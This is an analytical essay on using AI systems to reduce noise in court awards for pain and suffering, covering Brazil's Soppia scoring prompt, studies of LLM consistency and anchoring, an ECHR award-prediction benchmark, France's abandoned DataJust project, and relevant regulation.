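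A reviewing court that substitutes whatever sum it thinks right, as the Irish Court of Appeal did in *Collins v Parm*, replaces one noisy judgment with another. A panel of three should be less noisy than a single judge, but it can reduce variation only in the cases that somebody appeals. If a claimant gets £25,000 where most judges would have given £35,000, an appeal may cost more in legal fees than the £10,000 at stake, and the award will stand.

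## Can AI systems make awards more consistent?

Running a computer model again costs far less than asking two more judges for a figure, and a model can fill in the same criteria sheet for every claimant. At least one judge already uses AI in this way. Recent models can apply a clear legal rule identically hundreds of times. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether judges who use such a system give more similar awards for pain and distress. A system shared by all judges could also push every award towards the same wrong figure.

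### Twelve scores in a Brazilian labour court

*Soppia* (Araujo, 2025) describes a tool that Jorge Alberto Araujo, a labour judge in Porto Alegre, designed and uses on the bench. It is a detailed set of instructions for a large language model. The judge supplies the facts of a workplace injury, including medical reports and witness statements. The model then scores the claim from 1 to 5 on each of the twelve criteria in Article 223-G of Brazil's labour code and gives a reason for each score. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and classifies the harm as mild, medium, severe or very severe. Each class has a range of compensation, and the total determines whether the model recommends the lower, middle or upper third of that range.

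A higher score always points to a larger award, so the scale is reversed for mitigating factors. For example, an employer who did nothing to help the victim scores 5. The table below applies Araujo's weights to an invented claim by a packer whose hand never recovered after a machine crushed it.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the right violated | 1.5 | 4 | 6.0 |
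| Intensity of suffering or humiliation | 1.5 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Possibility of recovery | 2.5 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Personal and social repercussions | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Extent and duration of the effects | 2.0 | 5 | 10.0 |
| Circumstances of the harm | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Intent or fault | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous retraction or apology | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Efforts to reduce the harm | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Forgiveness by the victim | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
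| Economic situation of both sides | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Publicity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 14.6 | | 51.7 |

The weights add up to 14.6, so totals can run from 14.6, if every score is 1, to 73, if every score is 5. Raising the score for suffering from 1 to 5 adds only six points, about a tenth of that range, while forgiveness can add four. Many people would be surprised that forgiveness matters two-thirds as much as how badly the victim suffered, but because the weights are public, they can see this and object. Araujo cites forgiveness as an example of a factor with a lower weight, but the table of weights gives it 1.0, the same as the effects on the victim's family and working life.

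Araujo based the weights on experience and invites lawyers to challenge them and other judges to adjust them to their own convictions. This openness is attractive, but letting judges adjust the weights would bring back the noise that comes from weighing the same scores differently.

### A ceiling that became a guide

The labour code also caps awards at 20 times the victim's last salary for a grave offence and 50 times for the gravest, according to the text reproduced by FIEPR, the industry federation of the state of Paraná. For the gravest harm, a cleaner on R$2,000 a month could get at most R$100,000, while a manager on R$20,000 could get R$1 million. A temporary measure in 2017 removed this inequality by replacing the salary with the maximum social security benefit and setting limits of 3, 5, 20 and 50 times that amount for the four classes of offence.

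An association of labour judges and others asked the Supreme Court to strike down the limits. In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.050* (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2023), a majority kept the criteria and the classes, but only as guidance for the judge's reasoning. Judges may exceed the maximums if the circumstances and the principles of reasonableness, proportionality and equality justify it. Two justices would have granted the challenge in full. In *Voto conjunto ADI 5.870, 6.050. 6.069 e 6.082*, the reporting justice, Mendes (2023), explained that the legislature had wanted to ensure a minimum level of equality because awards differed so much around the country, but that any uniform measure must also respect that suffering differs from person to person.

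Soppia therefore works within an advisory scale, and a judge who follows it exactly still has to decide whether the case justifies more than the maximum. If the tool uses the victim's salary as its baseline, as Araujo suggests it may, it will also reproduce the difference between the cleaner's and the manager's awards, even if the model scores their injuries consistently.

### How scoring errors add up

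Suppose each of the twelve scores is typically off by one point (a standard deviation of 1). If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total score is 4.6, the square root of the sum of the squared weights (21.44). If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 14.6, the sum of the weights.

Whether this matters depends on where the classes begin and end. Suppose, for illustration, that they divide the range into four equal parts. Each is then 14.6 points wide, and the packer's 51.7 falls in the severe class, which runs from 43.8 to 58.4. If the errors follow a bell curve, these are the chances that they will move the claim into another class:

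| Which errors move together | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of a different class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 12% |
| Recovery and duration only | 5.6 | 20% |
| All twelve | 14.6 | 62% |

The middle row is more realistic than the first, because anyone who wrongly believes an injury is permanent will probably score it too high on both recovery and duration. The last row is an extreme case of the halo effect.

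If the packer earned R$3,000 a month, moving from the severe class to the very severe one would raise the statutory maximum from R$60,000 to R$150,000. Converting the total directly into money, without classes, would avoid this jump.

Araujo concludes that the framework can "significantly reduce judicial noise" but reports no experiment. The framework would trivially eliminate noise if every judge gave the same file to the same system, always got the same answer, and awarded that sum. But real judges would summarise the evidence differently, run the model at different times, perhaps use different models, and sometimes disregard the result.

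### Does a model give the same answer twice?

The best recent evidence that AI can make awards more consistent comes from *Silicon Formalism* (2026), by Saran and the law professor Eric Posner (not the judge Richard Posner, quoted earlier). It repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 American federal judges. In the case they considered, a court had already valued a car accident plaintiff's pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, which state's court was hearing the case, and which party was more sympathetic.

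The judges reached the legally correct answer, as the experimenters defined it, 52% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The other six models scored between 50% and 92%. In their earlier study of a war crimes appeal, *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran also found that a model followed precedent more closely than judges did.

Some of the judges' disagreement may have been lawful. In half of the cases, the choice of law depended on which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and Posner and Saran doubt that this flexible standard allowed only one answer. The judges also applied the cap less often than the law seemed to require, possibly because they thought the cap was unjust to a badly injured woman.

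The results for GPT-4.1, an older model, show that a system can be consistent and still be wrong. Its answers had no noise within either type of case, but they were right every time under the flexible standard and wrong every time under the fixed rule. This may be because it always preferred the law of the state where both parties lived.

These experiments also had only two possible answers, one of which was correct, at least under the fixed rule. Setting damages for pain means choosing a sum from a continuous range, with no rule that determines it. The 200 runs of GPT-5 are like asking one judge the same questions many times, so they show low occasion noise on this task, but not how much different models would disagree about the size of an award.

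Models have been much less steady when they had to weigh competing arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, repeatedly asked three models which party should win each of 500 disputes. They set the models to minimise random variation, but one model still changed its answer on 10.6% of the questions, another on 43.0% and the third on 50.4%. The models gave different weight to the same arguments in different runs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are newer, so they may be somewhat more stable. But deciding how much a lost hobby matters is more like weighing arguments than looking up which state's law applies.

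*Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes an experiment in which Choi reworded each of five legal scenarios 2,000 times. The rewording affected the models' answers, and affected each model differently. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across different model families and prompts. These findings are compatible, because models can be sensitive to wording and still vary less than people do. Neither study measured damages awards, so courts still lack the comparison they need between the spread of judges' awards and the spread of a model's.

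### Are models immune to anchors?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing an irrelevant number in an injury file affects the award a model proposes, but the closest evidence suggests that it would.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded material such as summaries, creative writing and code reviews, with and without information about earlier scores. Across 185,271 valid responses, seven of the eight gave lower grades when they saw this information. The shifts ranged from 0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations. In a separate test on 441 items, a warning reduced GPT-4.1's estimated loss of accuracy to zero, but with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step was less clearly useful.

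A claimant's demand in an injury file could similarly influence the model's award. A court could remove the demand before running the model, which is easier than making a judge forget it. But other numbers in the file, such as medical bills, are often relevant, so they can't always be removed.

The order of the evidence can also affect an AI system's judgments. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o's ratings of guilt depended on which passage came last and on whether it had to give a provisional rating halfway through. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects, and rewording the instructions did not reliably remove them.

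The effect of a provisional rating is a particular concern for a tool like Soppia, which requires twelve scores in a fixed order. If the score for suffering influences the later ones, the errors will be correlated and the total will be less reliable. Shuffling the criteria between runs would reveal this, as would scoring each criterion in a separate run without the earlier scores.

### Predicting awards in Strasbourg

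The largest test of whether AI can put a figure on non-pecuniary harm uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which sets awards for such harm on an "equitable basis" without a published formula. For *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues collected 14,575 of the Court's English-language judgments. They gave models the facts, the rights violated, details such as the country and year, and economic data, but withheld the applicant's claim and the Court's reasoning about compensation. The models could learn from older judgments before predicting awards in 2,897 later ones, from December 2021 to March 2026.

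The table shows the average difference between the predicted and the actual award for some of the methods.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the median of the older awards | €11,006 |
| CatBoost, a statistical model built from decision trees | €9,881 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, told to reason in steps | €10,782 |
| GPT-5.4, told to reason in steps | €16,266 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | €25,438 |

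CatBoost was the best method, but it improved on guessing the same amount for every case by only 10.2%. It was better at ranking cases than at valuing them. The correlation between its ranking and the Court's was 0.53, but its predictions accounted for only about 9% of the variance in the euro amounts. People also seem to find valuing harder than ranking, since judges' assessments of severity were more predictable than their awards.

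Some of the language models' errors were very large. In a case with 195 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, but the Court awarded €7,500. The model had apparently multiplied a sum per person by the number of applicants, while the Court had set a total for the group. Showing models up to five similar cases with their awards didn't reliably reduce their errors. The average error of GPT-OSS-20B fell from €16,748 to €11,674, but that of GPT-5.4 rose from €16,266 to €22,051.

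The averages may make language models look worse than they would in practice. In about a third of the later cases the Court awarded nothing, often for reasons that appear only in the part of the judgment the researchers withheld. A language model that predicted a normal award in such a case made a large error, but a judge would know why no award was due. For awards between €10,000 and €50,000, some language models came closer to the actual amount than CatBoost did. When Pu and colleagues gave two AI agents the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning on compensation, their average errors fell by about half, to roughly €8,800. That test can't show how much the claims alone influenced the agents, because the reasoning often reveals whether the Court awarded anything.

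A prediction could match past awards perfectly and still be wrong. Pu and colleagues point out that several sums may be legally defensible on the same facts, so their benchmark measures how closely a model matches the Court's past awards, not whether those awards were right. If the Court undervalues some kinds of suffering, a model could match it closely by learning to do the same.

Noise in the Court's awards also limits how accurately any model can predict them. Suppose three panels of its judges would award €6,000, €10,000 and €20,000 for the same violation. A system that always predicted the middle figure would be off by about €4,700 on average across the three panels. That gap would count as the system's error on the benchmark, even though it came from disagreement between the panels.

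Predictive accuracy is also different from consistency. The constant guess in the first row of the table is perfectly consistent, but it would award a torture victim the same amount as someone whose trial took too long. Pu and colleagues ran each language model only once in most tests, so their results don't show how much a model's figure would change if a court ran it again on the same case.

### Two attempts to build on past awards

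France's justice ministry tried to use past judgments nationwide through a project called DataJust. Deleris (2020), a ministry official, explained in *Datajust* that the project began partly because compensation for similar injuries varied so much. A March 2020 decree, *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020), gave the ministry two years to develop an algorithm that would help produce an advisory scale and inform victims. The ministry said in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale that the scale would cover non-pecuniary losses such as pain.

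According to slides from the Ministère de la Justice (2022), the software first had to be trained to recognise each type of loss in a judgment, match it to the sums claimed, offered and awarded, and extract the judge's reasons. Six lawyers labelled judgments by hand, and one data scientist developed the algorithm.

In January 2022, about two months before the deadline, the ministry reportedly abandoned the project. The technology news site ActuIA, relying on a report in Acteurs Publics, gives two reasons: the data came only from appeal decisions of 2017 to 2019, which left out every case that ended at first instance, and detecting and preventing bias would have taken more resources than were available. The ministry had not confirmed the decision at that point. The member of parliament Patrick Hetzel asked the ministry why the project had ended, what it had cost and what would happen to the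 data (*Justice prédictive DataJust*, 2022), but his question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended that June.

Language models can now do much of the reading that took DataJust's lawyers so long, but they can't supply the missing judgments. A scale built from appeals would still reflect the unusual cases that people appeal.

A smaller Brazilian project left more to the judge. Zabala (2019), in *A Bayesian Application in Judicial Decisions*, planned a tool for courts in the state of Rio Grande do Sul that would find past awards in similar cases and ask the judge to place the new case between 0 (pay the minimum) and 10 (pay the maximum). Leaving out an optional adjustment, the suggested sum is:

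suggested award = minimum + proportion × (maximum − minimum)

Suppose past awards run from R$2,000 to R$30,000. If one judge's rating translates into a proportion of 0.3 and another's into 0.6, the tool will suggest R$10,400 to the first and R$18,800 to the second, so their disagreement remains. The formula also depends heavily on the highest award. Adding a single award of R$100,000 to the database would raise the first judge's suggestion to R$31,400. Zabala expected the tool to reduce discrepancies between similar cases but had no results to report.

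### One error for everybody

When hundreds of judges each use their own scale, their errors are scattered, so some claimants get too much and others too little. A shared AI system can replace these scattered errors with a single error that affects every claimant.

Suppose three judges would award £20,000, £50,000 and £80,000 for an injury worth £50,000 on the court's scale. They all consult a system that undervalues psychological harm and suggests £35,000. If each moves two-thirds of the way towards the suggestion, they will award £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000. The standard deviation falls from about £24,500 to £8,200, so a noise audit would show a large improvement. But the average award has fallen by a fifth, and if judges across the country use the system, average awards for that type of injury will fall nationally.

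A badly chosen set of comparable cases can do similar harm, but usually to one claimant at a time, because the next court will choose different cases. A national AI system repeats its mistake until someone corrects it. If its developers update it with awards it influenced, the mistake will look like settled practice.

Averaging many runs of the system would not remove the error those runs share. Using several models would help more if their errors differ. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found some overlap in which questions were unstable for their three models. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11 or 12 expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. Most of the instability was still specific to one model. The overlap is only indirect evidence that models share errors about damages, because it concerns which questions were difficult rather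 than whether the models made the same mistakes.

The suggested £35,000 acted as an anchor in this example. Judges may find such a figure harder to resist than a lawyer's demand, because it comes with reasons and no obvious self-interest. Araujo also recommends Soppia to lawyers preparing claims and companies assessing their risks. If judges, lawyers and companies all use it, the claimant's demand, the employer's offer and the judge's calculation may agree, and the judge could mistake them for independent opinions even though all three rely on the same weights.

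To limit the influence of the system's figure, judges could write down their own sum before seeing it, as they could with past awards. A court could also show them the scores and the evidence for each, without an amount. Either step would make judges less likely to follow the system's figure, whether it was wrong or good, and so would leave more noise.

A shared AI system is far easier to audit than each judge's private scale, which makes it safer in one respect. In an afternoon, a court can have a model value the same injury a thousand times while changing only the claimant's sex, income or demand, which would be impossible with a judge. GPT-4.1's mistake about the fixed rule was obvious as soon as researchers tested the model. As with an official table, one decision can then correct the error for everyone, but somebody has to run the tests and have the power to act on the results.

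### The experiment that is missing

To find out whether a tool like Soppia reduces noise, researchers could give the same injury files to four randomly chosen groups of judges.

| Group | Help provided |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond what judges normally use |
| 2 | A paper form with the twelve criteria, weights and classes |
| 3 | The same form, with scores and reasons from a model |
| 4 | The same as group 3, plus the model's suggested range |

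Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show what the criteria achieve without any AI. The difference between groups 2 and 3 would be the effect of the model's scores, and the difference between groups 3 and 4 would be the effect of showing a figure. If no group used the paper form, the researchers might credit the AI with an improvement that the form could have produced.

As in any noise audit, the files should range from mild to very severe injuries. The main result would be the relative spread of awards within each case, reported alongside the average award. In group 4, the researchers could secretly raise some of the suggested ranges by 30% and see how many judges noticed. They would have to use fictional cases and tell the judges about the change afterwards.

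AI models need their own noise audit. Researchers would run each file perhaps fifty times on each of several models, then repeat this with the evidence in a different order, the prompt reworded and the claimant's demand changed. Some judges should also write the summary for the model from the full documents. If one judge writes that the claimant "reports some pain" and another that he "is in constant pain", their results will differ even if the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

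The experiment would need many judges. With one file and twenty judges in each group, chance alone would typically change the ratio between the two groups' spreads by about 23%, assuming that the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve. Twenty judges per group would therefore be enough to detect a halving of the noise. Detecting a reduction of one-eighth, the size of the reduction that the French child-support table produced among trainee judges, would take about 250 judges per group. Using several files would reduce the number of judges needed, but not in proportion to the number of files, because a generous judge tends to be generous in every file.

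### What the rules allow

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, adopted Resolution 615 on 11 March 2025 to govern how courts develop and use AI. Judges may use language models as an aid but may not let them decide cases, and judges remain fully responsible for the decision. The resolution's high-risk category covers any system that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, and expressly includes systems that quantify damages. A tool that only organised the evidence under twelve headings would be easier to justify than one that also produced a figure for the award.

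The European Union's AI Act also classifies systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A system that proposes an award for pain would almost certainly qualify, while software that only removes names from judgments would not. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

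The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is hard to define for an award that has no correct amount. Developers could report how closely their system matches past awards, as the Strasbourg benchmark does, but that would not show whether judges who use the system agree with one another more than judges who don't.
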